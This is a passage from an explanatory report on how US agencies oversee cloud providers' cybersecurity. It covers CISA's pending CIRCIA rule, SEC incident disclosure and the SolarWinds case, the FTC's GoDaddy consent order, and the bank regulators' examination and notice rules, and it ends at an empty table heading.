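Reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and similar state and local laws, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain them with a public-records request. Filing a report does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing one, and neither the report nor drafts written solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in court. These protections don't cover the underlying facts, so a customer suing over lost data can still demand the server logs that the provider kept for its own purposes.

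CISA must share each report with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. The agencies can use it to respond to threats and to investigate or prosecute the attackers. When CISA warns other companies or the public, it must leave out anything that identifies the victim.

### What happens if a provider does not report

CISA would first have to find out about the attack, whether from the press, other parts of government, or its own analysis. If its director had reason to believe a provider had failed to report, the director could ask the provider for information. An answer to that request would get the same protections as an ordinary report.

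If the provider did not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director could issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. If the provider ignored the subpoena, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. Under the U.S. Code, the director can also pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the provider. A provider that has missed the deadline therefore has a strong reason to answer the first request.

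The statute sets no fine for failing to report, but a provider with government business could be suspended or debarred, which would bar it from federal contracts. Under the proposal, CISA's director must refer cases that may justify either action to the responsible official at the Department of Homeland Security. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a report could also face criminal penalties.

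Emil Sayegh, chief executive of CyberSheath, said that CIRCIA would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority" (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). It would give the agency powers over private companies that it does not now use for incident reporting. But CISA would have difficulty discovering an attack that never became public and that no other agency knew about.

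### The 2026 town halls

Companies and trade groups objected to much of the 2024 proposal, so CISA scheduled public meetings for March and April 2026. It could not hold them because its parent department's funding lapsed from 14 February to 30 April. A Federal Register notice, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2026), moved them to 15–18 June, with the information technology sector on the last day.

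CISA asked whether cloud providers and managed service providers, which run IT systems for other companies, should have their own coverage test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It also asked whether to keep the size test at all, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA announces town halls to gather input on CIRCIA proposed rule*.

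These two questions are connected because if CISA only dropped the size test, a very large provider without federal customers would have to report only if it met another sector test, most likely the one for sensitive software. A cloud test would cover that provider, and could also cover a small one that hosts several hospitals. It would be hard to decide which other companies to include, because the proposed definition of a cloud provider covers companies that sell software over a network, as many software companies now do. A test limited to IaaS, or to providers with a certain number of critical infrastructure customers, would be narrower.

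Fein and colleagues report that many speakers wanted the size test removed. Others warned that the definition of an incident would bring CISA too many reports of little value. The storage flaw example partly supports that warning, but CISA forecasts fewer than one report per entity over eleven years, which suggests a manageable number. That forecast could be too low if a few attacks on large providers each affected thousands of customers.

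Speakers also objected to the contents of the reports. A report would have to describe the affected systems, where they are, how they were defended and which weaknesses the attacker used. Thousands of such reports in one place would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The statute requires CISA to protect the reports at least to the government's "moderate" security standard. CISA said it was willing to hear suggestions on how to ask for less information.

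CISA replied that companies could report what they knew by the 72-hour deadline and add the rest later. Congress set that deadline, so CISA had little room to change it. Speakers from several sectors also asked CISA to accept reports that companies already file with other agencies. The statute allows this under certain conditions, but in the proposal CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

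CISA made no firm commitment to narrow the rule. It repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording and objective criteria, which Fein and colleagues take as a sign that it was considering changes. That is plausible, but CISA might have asked only to test whether critics had a workable alternative.

### Where the final rule stands

Congress gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to finish the rule, so the deadline was October 2025. In August 2025, the government moved its target to May 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). It missed that date too, and in July 2026 it set a new target of September. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October.

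White House review can take up to 90 days, in this case until 30 December 2026. The law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that many final rules clear review within a few weeks. This one had been under review for almost six weeks when Mascellino reported that it was still pending. Companies and trade groups can ask to meet with White House officials during the review, so the text may still change.

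Fein and colleagues wrote in September that the requirements were unlikely to change substantially, while Wiley considered it unclear how far CISA had revised the proposal. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

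Meanwhile, on 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. It covers the type of attack and describes the attacker's methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. CISA did not say whether it would use the form for mandatory reports. Mandatory reporting will begin on a date set in the final rule, which may differ from the rule's publication date.

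## What do the SEC and the FTC require of a provider?

The SEC requires a publicly traded provider to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to investors, and to describe each year how it manages cyber risk. The FTC requires nearly every provider, publicly traded or not, to maintain reasonable security and describe it truthfully.

A provider with weak security can satisfy the SEC by accurately disclosing it to investors, but the FTC could still act against the provider because weak security can itself be unlawful under consumer protection law. Neither agency licenses providers, so a company can start renting out servers without asking either of them, and it may hear from them only after something has gone wrong.

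### The four-day filing

A publicly traded company files a Form 8-K, a short public notice, when something important happens between its regular reports. The SEC's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023) added Item 1.05 to the form, which requires the company to describe the material aspects of a cybersecurity incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business. If some of this is still unknown, the company says so and amends the filing later.

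The four business days start when the company decides the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. Suppose a provider finds an intruder on Monday 2 November 2026 and spends ten days working out what the intruder copied. If it concludes on Thursday 12 November that the incident is material, it must file by Wednesday 18 November. If CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline had been in force, the provider would probably have had to report to CISA by 5 November, almost two weeks before it had to tell investors.

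To keep companies from putting off the decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. A company would break this rule if it postponed a board committee's meeting beyond the time the committee normally takes to convene, or rewrote its internal procedures to allow more time. It doesn't need to finish its investigation before deciding. If it knows that an intruder has taken a large amount of especially important data, it may already know enough.

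### What makes an incident material

The test for materiality comes from Supreme Court decisions on securities law. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important when deciding how to invest, or if it would significantly change the total mix of information available. Companies should resolve doubts about materiality in favour of investors.

Some companies wanted a numerical threshold instead, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can damage a company's reputation or customer relationships without crossing any financial threshold.

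A company can't avoid the test by treating one campaign as many small attacks. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* reproduces the SEC's definition of an incident, which includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". One of the SEC's examples is several attackers using the same flaw and together causing material harm.

Materiality depends on how important an attack is to shareholders of the whole publicly traded company, so it is a poor guide to how much the attack harms everyone else. AWS is part of Amazon, which also has a huge retail business. An attack that stopped a thousand AWS customers from working for a day might have little effect on Amazon's finances, while a smaller attack could be material to a company that only rents out servers. Amazon would still have to consider any damage to its reputation.

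### Incidents on rented systems

Many companies asked the SEC to exempt attacks on systems they rent, since they have less control over those systems and see less of what happens on them. The SEC declined, reasoning that investors would care about a significant data breach wherever the data was stored, and it noted companies' growing reliance on cloud services.

An attack on a provider can therefore require a filing from the provider, its customers, both or neither. In the earlier example, an intruder uses one flaw in a provider's storage service to copy the files of a hospital, a national bank, a city and a design studio. If only the provider and the bank are publicly traded, only they have to consider a filing, and they may reach different conclusions. The provider might regard four affected customers as minor, while the bank might regard the loss of its customers' records as very serious.

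The bank would have to rely on what the provider told it. The SEC's rule generally doesn't require customers to make inquiries beyond their normal channels of communication with a provider, so the bank's contract largely determines how much it knows when it makes its decision.

### Why a public filing can undermine a confidential report

A company's report to CISA is confidential, which lets the government investigate and warn other potential victims without alerting the attacker. A Form 8-K is public, so the attacker can read it too. Companies told the SEC that filing during an attack could reveal that they had discovered the intruder and make the intruder harder to remove. The filing could also prompt other criminals to look for the same flaw. That danger is greater when the flaw is at a provider that many companies use.

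The SEC responded by reducing what companies must disclose. It dropped proposed requirements to state whether the attack was continuing, whether the attacker had compromised data and whether the company had fixed the problem. Companies may also leave out technical details if disclosing them would impede their response. These changes largely answer the complaint that filings would give criminals a road map. They do less to reduce the risk of alerting the intruder, because even a vague filing reveals that the company knows about the attack.

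The SEC accepted that some of this risk would remain, but thought investors' need for timely information justified it. It pointed to evidence that late disclosure can leave shares mispriced and that insiders or the attackers can profit by trading before the news comes out.

A company can delay its filing if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk and notifies the SEC in writing:

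| Delay | Maximum length | Permitted reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | National security or public safety |
| Second | 30 more days | National security or public safety |
| Third, in extraordinary circumstances | 60 more days | National security only |

In the example above, the maximum delay would move the deadline from 18 November 2026 to 18 March 2027. Any further delay would need a special order from the SEC. CISA, the FBI or a bank regulator can ask the Attorney General for a delay but can't grant one, because the SEC wanted a single point of contact to keep the process workable. An ordinary criminal investigation isn't enough by itself to justify a delay, even if publicity would make the criminal harder to catch.

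A public filing also reduces the legal protection of a CISA report, since regulators can act on anything the company has told investors.

Commenters alleged that Item 1.05 conflicted with many other federal rules. The SEC agreed about only one, a Federal Communications Commission rule that made telecoms companies wait before announcing certain breaches, and wrote an exception for it. The SEC saw no conflict with CIRCIA, reasoning that CIRCIA helps the government respond to threats while Item 1.05 informs investors. These different purposes explain why both duties exist, but a company under attack still has to manage how each duty affects the other.

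### The annual description of risk management

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main disclosure instructions for companies, applies whether or not there has been an attack. In its annual report, a company must describe its processes, "if any", for assessing, identifying and managing material cyber risks. It must explain whether such risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. It must also describe how its board oversees these risks and what part management plays.

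The words "if any" mean that Item 106 does not require a company to have a security programme. The SEC wrote that it did not intend to influence how companies manage cyber risk. It dropped several proposed requirements, including that companies describe their recovery plans and their directors' cybersecurity expertise, partly because detailed answers could help attackers.

Item 106 requires a publicly traded cloud provider to describe its own processes. It also requires the provider's publicly traded customers to describe in general terms how they handle risks from outside suppliers, but they don't have to name their cloud provider. An investor can therefore learn that a bank checks its suppliers without learning that the bank depends heavily on AWS.

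### The SolarWinds case

The SEC's best-known attempt to punish misleading statements about cybersecurity was its case against the software company SolarWinds. State-backed hackers had used the company's Orion software to enter many company and government systems in an attack known as Sunburst, according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*. The compromise of SolarWinds' updates was one reason Congress passed CIRCIA.

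The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023. It alleged that the company had presented cyber risks to investors as only hypothetical and had misdescribed its security practices. *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, notes that the case was unusual because the SEC charged a security chief personally and because it argued that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls, the checks meant to protect a company's assets and keep its books accurate.

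If the accounting argument had succeeded, the SEC could have penalized a publicly traded provider for poor security even if the provider had described that security honestly. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the argument in July 2024, ruling that the accounting provisions did not cover cybersecurity controls.

He also dismissed most of the other claims. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, he found that the company's Form 8-K filings about the attack were not misleading, and that many of its earlier statements were "puffery", meaning boasts too vague to support a fraud claim. The surviving claims concerned the "Security Statement" on the company's website, a description of its security practices that Brown had allegedly promoted.

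The two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), that settlement never materialized. On 20 November 2025, they instead jointly asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, on the sole condition that the defendants give up any claims against the government arising from the litigation. The SEC got so little from this ending that it looks more like a withdrawal than the negotiated settlement Mondaq describes.

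In its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said the dismissal was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The Harvard forum's article interprets the dismissal as part of a narrower approach to enforcement.

The case did not test Item 1.05, because the disputed statements came before the 2023 rule. The claim that survived is the most useful part for a cloud provider. Under the ruling, a false, detailed description of security on a company's website can support a fraud case, even if the company wrote it mainly for customers. But this was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the dismissal means that no court will decide whether SolarWinds misled anyone.

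### Has the SEC changed its rules in 2026?

Items 1.05 and 106 were still in force in early December 2026, despite a long campaign by banks against them. Five banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. The *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure Rule*, published by the securities industry group SIFMA, argues that public disclosure directly conflicts with confidential reporting, that the Attorney General's delay is too complex and narrow, and that companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones.

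The SEC does not appear to have answered the petition. But it opened a wider review in January 2026, when its chairman, Paul Atkins, told staff to examine all of Regulation S-K. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins complained that the regulation leads companies to disclose a lot of immaterial information along with what is material. The SEC invited comments until 13 April.

The banking groups used this opportunity to repeat their request. In a letter of 10 April, they asked the SEC to rescind both items, or else narrow them and give companies more legal protection for statements about future cyber risks, according to the securities law blog Free Writings. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda had already suggested streamlining Item 106.

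The review has so far produced a proposal to simplify disclosures about executive pay, which the SEC issued on 13 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). A proposal on Item 106 could come later. One on Item 1.05 is less certain, because that item belongs to Form 8-K and a review of Regulation S-K need not include it.

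An expert quoted in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* thinks the banks are wrong to treat confidential sharing and public disclosure as substitutes. This seems right, because a confidential report to CISA doesn't help someone deciding whether to buy the company's shares. The banks' objection to the timing is stronger, but the SEC could meet it by making delays easier to obtain, without abolishing the filing requirement.

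### The FTC's two tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It doesn't mention cybersecurity, but the FTC has long used it against companies with poor security. Messieh (2024) counted 47 such cases in *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a provider advertises round-the-clock monitoring that it doesn't carry out, the FTC can act without waiting for an attack.

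A practice can be unfair even if the company never made a promise about it. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. The injury must also outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition, so a company would probably not have to adopt a security measure that costs far more than the harm it would prevent.

The FTC applied both tests to GoDaddy, a web hosting company with about five million customers. The FTC's *Complaint* made this case for unfairness:

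| Part of the test | The FTC's argument |
|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Attackers stole log-in details and card numbers, altered customers' websites and redirected visitors |
| Not reasonably avoidable | Customers couldn't see which protections were missing, and most visitors didn't know that GoDaddy hosted the sites |
| Not outweighed by benefits | GoDaddy could have fixed the problems with well-known, low-cost technology |

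The FTC also accused GoDaddy of deception. The company had advertised "award-winning security" and claimed that its security team watched over websites around the clock. It had also said that it followed the Privacy Shield principles, a set of commitments to protect data transferred from the European Union and Switzerland, including a commitment to reasonable security.

### What the FTC alleged about GoDaddy

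GoDaddy settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The allegations are still a detailed account of what the FTC considers unreasonable at a hosting company.

GoDaddy allegedly didn't know what equipment it had. In September 2020 its main inventory listed about 15,000 devices, but the company later identified about 450,000. In late 2019 it had 30,000 servers running operating systems that no longer received security updates, with no central way to find them. It kept some activity logs for only seven days, or not at all, although its policy required at least a year. Until after March 2020, employees could log in with administrative powers using only a username and password.

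An intruder got into GoDaddy's shared hosting service in October 2019 and stayed for about six months without setting off any alarms. The company discovered the problem only because activity in its network, perhaps by a different intruder, took down its home page and led it to hire an outside security firm, which found malicious files on about 45,000 servers. The intruder had got the log-in details of about 28,000 customers and 199 employee accounts, and later stole about 1,000 payment card numbers.

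In November 2021 an attacker used stolen credentials to query data on 1.2 million GoDaddy customers through a tool meant for customer service staff. In December 2022 GoDaddy found that an intruder had gotten in through a malicious file the company had failed to remove, and it believed this was the same attacker. Customer inquiries alerted the company both times.

The complaint also shows how the FTC treats shared responsibility. GoDaddy rented out some servers that customers had to manage and update themselves. The FTC blamed GoDaddy for connecting those servers to the shared hosting service, where GoDaddy was responsible for the software. The first intruder probably came in through a server that a customer had left unpatched and then crossed that connection. The FTC did not blame GoDaddy for failing to update the customer-managed servers. A provider may therefore leave some security work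 to its customers, but it has to protect everyone else when those customers neglect it.

### A consent order as a rule for one company

The FTC announced its settlement with GoDaddy in January 2025 and made it final on 21 May 2025, according to National Law Review's *FTC Order with GoDaddy Finalized Over Lax Data Security* (2025). The settlement is a consent order, a set of instructions that the company agrees to follow and that the FTC can enforce against that company alone.

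The FTC's *Decision and Order* gives the vague word "reasonable" a detailed meaning. GoDaddy had 90 days to set up a written security programme, with a qualified employee in charge. The order also requires it to:

- scan its networks for vulnerabilities every day, and hire or assign people to try to break in at least once a year;
- disconnect hardware running unsupported software, or control the risk and plan a date for disconnecting it;
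- require employees to use a second form of identification that resists phishing, and offer customers a second form too;
- test the security of any hosting business it buys, and fix material risks before connecting that business's systems to its own.

Many of these instructions correspond to specific allegations. For instance, the one about acquisitions follows from GoDaddy's purchase of a European host with many outdated servers.

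An independent assessor must review the programme after the first year and then every two years for 20 years. The FTC can reject GoDaddy's choice of assessor, and the assessor may not rely primarily on management's word. A senior executive must certify compliance each year. The order normally lasts 20 years, but the 20 years restart if the government sues GoDaddy for breaking it, unless the case fails.

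The FTC's order against GoDaddy contains no fine, but violating it can lead to one. ThaiCERT's *The FTC Accuses GoDaddy of Cybersecurity Failures Spanning Several Years* gave the maximum as $51,744 per violation at the time of the proposed settlement.

GoDaddy must also report an incident to the FTC within ten days if the law requires it to tell any federal, state or local government body that someone has gained unauthorized access to consumers' information. The report must include copies of any materially different notices it sent to other government bodies. If CISA's final rule covers GoDaddy, those copies could include its confidential CIRCIA report. The FTC would then have the information directly from GoDaddy, so CIRCIA's limit on information obtained "solely" through a report to CISA might not apply.

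GoDaddy must also offer customers a second form of identification that doesn't require a telephone number, and it may use any information it collects for this purpose only to authenticate log-ins. If the government adopted a customer verification rule, GoDaddy presumably couldn't use a telephone number collected for log-ins to check a customer's identity, and would have to ask for the number again.

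The GoDaddy order doesn't bind other hosting companies, but they can read it to learn what the FTC expects. A much smaller host might reasonably do less, since the FTC judged GoDaddy's security against its "size and complexity", but the order doesn't specify how much less.

### How the Safeguards Rule reaches providers

The FTC's Safeguards Rule sets general security requirements for financial businesses that the bank regulators don't supervise, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and car dealers that arrange loans. Each must run a written security programme to protect its customers' information.

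The rule affects cloud providers through these businesses. A mortgage broker that stores loan applications in the cloud must choose a provider capable of protecting them, require that protection in the contract, and periodically reassess the provider. If the provider falls short, the FTC can hold the broker responsible under the rule. The FTC would normally have to use Section 5 to act against the provider itself.

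Since May 2024, the broker has also had to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without authorization. This duty falls on the broker, even though the provider may hold most of the evidence. A small broker has little power to negotiate special terms with AWS or Microsoft, so it probably relies on their standard contracts and audit reports.

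The GoDaddy order uses the same method. GoDaddy must select suppliers that can protect its hosting services and bind them by contract to do so. GoDaddy rents some of its server space from AWS, so the order indirectly affects AWS, even though the FTC made no allegations against it.

### FTC cases since GoDaddy

The FTC does not appear to have brought a data security case against a hosting or cloud infrastructure company in 2026. Its closest recent case was against a cloud customer, Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools and allegedly failed to protect student information it kept in cloud databases. The FTC gave final approval to its order against the company on 5 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026).

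The Illuminate case shows that a company keeps its duties when it rents storage from a well-known provider. It may also point to lighter supervision. When the FTC first announced this settlement and one with another company in December 2025, both orders were due to last ten years instead of the usual 20, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders* noted. Two orders are not many, but a provider that settled now could reasonably ask for the shorter term.

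### One statement, two agencies

If a provider's public description of its security is false, the SEC can argue that it misled investors, and the FTC can argue that it misled customers. SolarWinds described its security in a Security Statement, and GoDaddy gave similar assurances in a "Trust Center." Both agencies acted against Blackbaud, a cloud software company, over the same breach.

The simplest way to avoid a deception claim is to promise less. A provider could replace a specific description of its safeguards with general language about taking security seriously, which Judge Engelmayer might have called puffery. Customers would then know less about what they were buying. But under the FTC's unfairness test, even a provider that promises nothing must keep its security reasonable.

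Enforcement also depends on each agency's priorities, which can change with its leadership and with how much control the White House has over it. The SEC can quickly abandon a major case, as it did with SolarWinds. By contrast, the FTC proposed its GoDaddy order in the last days of the Biden administration and finalized it under President Trump.

Even so, the order came more than five years after the first intruder entered GoDaddy's systems. The FTC can investigate a provider at any time, but a provider doesn't need to show the FTC that its security is reasonable before it opens for business. An agency that licensed providers could have inspected GoDaddy before it took on millions of customers, and might have noticed that most of the company's servers were missing from its inventory.

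## How do Treasury and the bank regulators reach cloud providers?

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC can examine the services a cloud provider performs for a bank without waiting for a breach. Treasury has no such power. As the risk management agency for the financial sector, it studies shared risks, brings regulators and companies together, and publishes advice. Providers also take on duties by contract, because regulators hold financial firms responsible for work they outsource.

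The OCC is formally a bureau of Treasury but supervises banks independently. A Treasury study creates no duties for anyone.

### Treasury's 2023 review of cloud adoption

Treasury published its study of cloud use in finance in February 2023. It worked with ten members of the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), a group of 18 federal and state organisations that Treasury chairs, and combined their research with interviews and roundtables. JPMorgan Chase, several small banks, AWS, Microsoft and IBM took part, but Google is not on the published list of participants. Treasury did not attribute comments, which probably made participants franker but prevents readers from checking how many firms held a given view.

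Many financial firms wanted more information from providers. Some had learned only after an incident how many data centres they relied on. Others wanted the results of security tests instead of written assurances, or a clearer account of which cloud services depend on which others. Large early customers were often the most satisfied. Providers answered that repeated inspections of data centres added little assurance and were hard to arrange without endangering other customers.

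Firms of every size found contracts difficult to negotiate. A provider offered one early customer terms that would have let the provider end the service without notice, but the customer eventually negotiated a notice period. A smaller firm struggled to get the backup arrangement it wanted. Some American firms thought European firms could get audit rights more easily, because European guidance requires financial firms to obtain them. If they are right, a rule that binds only customers can still help those customers negotiate with providers.

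The review also found that a failure at AWS, Microsoft or Google could affect many financial firms at once. A large provider can fix a newly discovered flaw quickly for all its customers, so the review didn't treat size as a problem in itself. The danger depends on what each bank runs in the cloud, and regulators could not combine that information across banks. They had no common definition of a critical cloud service, no shared way to measure concentration, and different powers to collect data.

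Switching providers is a slow solution. No firm said it could run its core operations on several public clouds at once, and most plans for leaving a provider assumed the move would take months or years. The review's other concerns were shortages of skilled staff, outages that spread between regions, and conflicting foreign rules.

Treasury imposed no new requirements and neither encouraged nor discouraged cloud use. Its next steps were closer cooperation among regulators, joint exercises, common definitions and better measurement. They did not include a new regulator for cloud providers or wider powers to examine them.

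### The steering group and the 2024 guidance

In May 2023 Treasury launched the Cloud Executive Steering Group to follow up on the review. Its five co-chairs came from Treasury, the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the bank PNC and the payments company Mastercard. *U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group* (2023) lists six objectives. Most concerned advice, vocabulary and information sharing, but Treasury itself was to determine whether regulators already had enough power over cloud providers.

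The group published its main documents on 17 July 2024, including a common vocabulary, a guide to moving to the cloud, advice on managing suppliers, and an assessment of existing oversight powers, according to FedScoop's *Treasury group unveils guidance for financial sector on cloud adoption*. Todd Conklin, a Treasury official, said suppliers had often "forced" the smallest firms into the cloud before the firms were ready. Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, asked whether agencies should strengthen some of the regulations covering the top providers.

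One of the documents, SIFMA's *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations*, is a voluntary list of points for a firm to raise when it negotiates with a provider. A small bank can use it to find out what is missing from a contract, but the provider can still refuse to negotiate. U.S. Treasury (2024) announced plans for further papers on concentration and on responding to cloud incidents.

In February 2026 Treasury used a similar partnership with industry to release a vocabulary and a risk management framework for financial firms that use AI. Both were again advice to customers. Treasury also had a part in the November 2026 chip-access rule, which has a different purpose from its work on bank resilience.

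### How regulators examine a provider

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were setting up jointly owned companies to share the cost of computers. The U.S. Code's *Regulation and examination of bank service companies* lets the regulator of such a company's principal investor examine the company as it would examine the investor. The act also covers outside companies that work for banks. Congress strengthened the regulators' direct authority over these outside companies in 1978, according to Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy.

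The act lists services such as calculating interest, preparing statements, bookkeeping and data processing. It does not mention the cloud, but a provider that maintains a bank's account records is probably processing data for it. In a November 2025 request for information, the OCC listed cloud processing and cloud storage among the essential services that outside companies provide to banks.

A bank must tell its regulator about a covered service within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. The three agencies then decide case by case whether to examine the provider. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, they consider how critical the service is, how many institutions use it and how much risk it carries. Examiners generally rate a technology company's auditing, management, systems development, and service delivery and support. The provider's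 client banks receive part of the examiners' report, either automatically or on request.

Regulators have used this power on a major cloud provider at least once. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. Examination reports are confidential, so it is hard for the public to judge how often such visits happen or how thorough they are.

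The power covers only services to banks, so examiners can't use it to look at what AWS does for an airline on the same hardware. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, has no equivalent power. It had one to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, but that expired in 2001. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior financial regulators, has recommended giving the NCUA and the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adequate powers over suppliers.

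The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) also lack a general power of this kind. They and the Federal Reserve can examine an outside service if it is "integral" to one of the payment or clearing systems the government has designated as especially important. Otherwise, the SEC and CFTC must rely on the firms they supervise, or on audit rights in those firms' contracts. Some agencies told Treasury that this may work less well than a legal power.

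Staffing is limited too. Open Banker estimates that about 600 of roughly 10,000 federal bank examiners specialize in information technology. These specialists also have to examine the banks themselves. The FDIC alone carried out 1,271 technology examinations of state-chartered banks in 2021.

Regulators have given mixed signals in 2026 about how they will use their powers. In August the OCC and the FDIC directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). On 11 September regulators issued a statement on supervising core providers, the companies whose software runs a bank's accounts and transactions. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) described that day's proposals as increasing oversight of these companies, which regulators said sometimes gave banks little information.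 The statement's title, as listed in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), limits it to certain services for community banks, so it may affect AWS mainly as a supplier to core providers.

### Notice of a disruption

A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer incident. An incident qualifies if it has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, services to a large part of the bank's customers, a major line of business, or operations that matter to the country's financial stability. It need not be an attack, so a faulty update could count, though it probably would not under CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule.

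A provider whose service falls under the Bank Service Company Act must itself notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, the service for four hours or more. The four hours refer to the length of the disruption, not a deadline for notice. If a provider realizes at 9 a.m. that a failure will stop banks' payments until evening, it must tell them then rather than wait until 1 p.m.

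The provider notifies the banks, and each bank decides whether to notify its regulator. This makes sense because the same failure may stop one bank's payments and only slow another's internal training site. But a regulator could receive twenty reports from banks before it hears from the provider, which knows the cause.

Regulators have made a weaker promise in return. They say they will tell banks within 72 hours when the regulators themselves suffer data breaches, but the promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce, according to Pape (2026) in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*.

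### Duties that arrive by contract

Bank regulators also influence cloud providers by telling banks how to choose and supervise suppliers. The current guidance, the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), divides the relationship into planning, choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring, and ending the arrangement (RegReport, *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies*, 2023). A bank moving its payment system to Azure would review Microsoft's security before signing, seek a contract that gives it enough information, monitor the service's performance, and plan how to leave.

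The guidance isn't binding, but banks must follow separate security standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. Those standards give banks much the same duties towards suppliers as the FTC's Safeguards Rule gives mortgage brokers. Rules for other financial firms can put similar pressure on cloud providers. A stock exchange, for example, must have plans reasonably designed to restore its critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption. If it runs those systems in the cloud, it needs a provider that can support that deadline.

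On 11 September 2026 the three bank regulators and the NCUA proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a less detailed version. They have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two:

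| Subject | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| List of suppliers | Banks should list all of them | A list "may be useful"; banks may leave out low-risk suppliers |
| Closest attention | Suppliers that support "critical activities" | "Higher-risk" relationships, judged by the size and likelihood of harm |
| Contracts and monitoring | Detailed lists of points to consider | No such lists |
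| The bank's own assessment of risk | No special deference | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" |

The proposal could lead banks to focus less on rare but severe cloud failures. Apart from legal violations, a relationship counts as higher-risk if a disruption could materially harm the bank's finances and has a material likelihood of happening. A bank might reasonably conclude that a long AWS outage would be disastrous but is very unlikely. The proposal would also drop the concept of critical activities, although Treasury had complained in its review that regulators lacked a common definition of critical services. Banks would still be responsible for what their suppliers do, and small banks would spend less time documenting minor suppliers such as office cleaners.

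The SEC's amended Regulation S-P applies the same approach to brokers, investment advisers, investment funds and transfer agents. Each must have procedures for overseeing suppliers that handle its customers' information. The procedures must be designed to ensure that a supplier tells the firm within 72 hours of learning of a break-in to a system holding that information. The firm then generally has up to 30 days to notify the people affected. The SEC set compliance dates of 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones.

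Regulation S-P places these duties on the financial firm, so the SEC would normally pursue a broker whose provider failed to notify it. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement for a written contract between the firm and its provider. A firm will usually want one anyway, since it is the simplest way to get the provider to promise notice within 72 hours.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) follows a similar pattern for health privacy. A hospital that stores patient records in the cloud must sign an agreement that requires the provider to protect the records and report breaches. Under HIPAA, the provider also answers directly to the Department of Health and Human Services, even if it holds only encrypted records without the key.

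| Provider's customer | What triggers notice to the customer | Provider's deadline | Where the provider's duty comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
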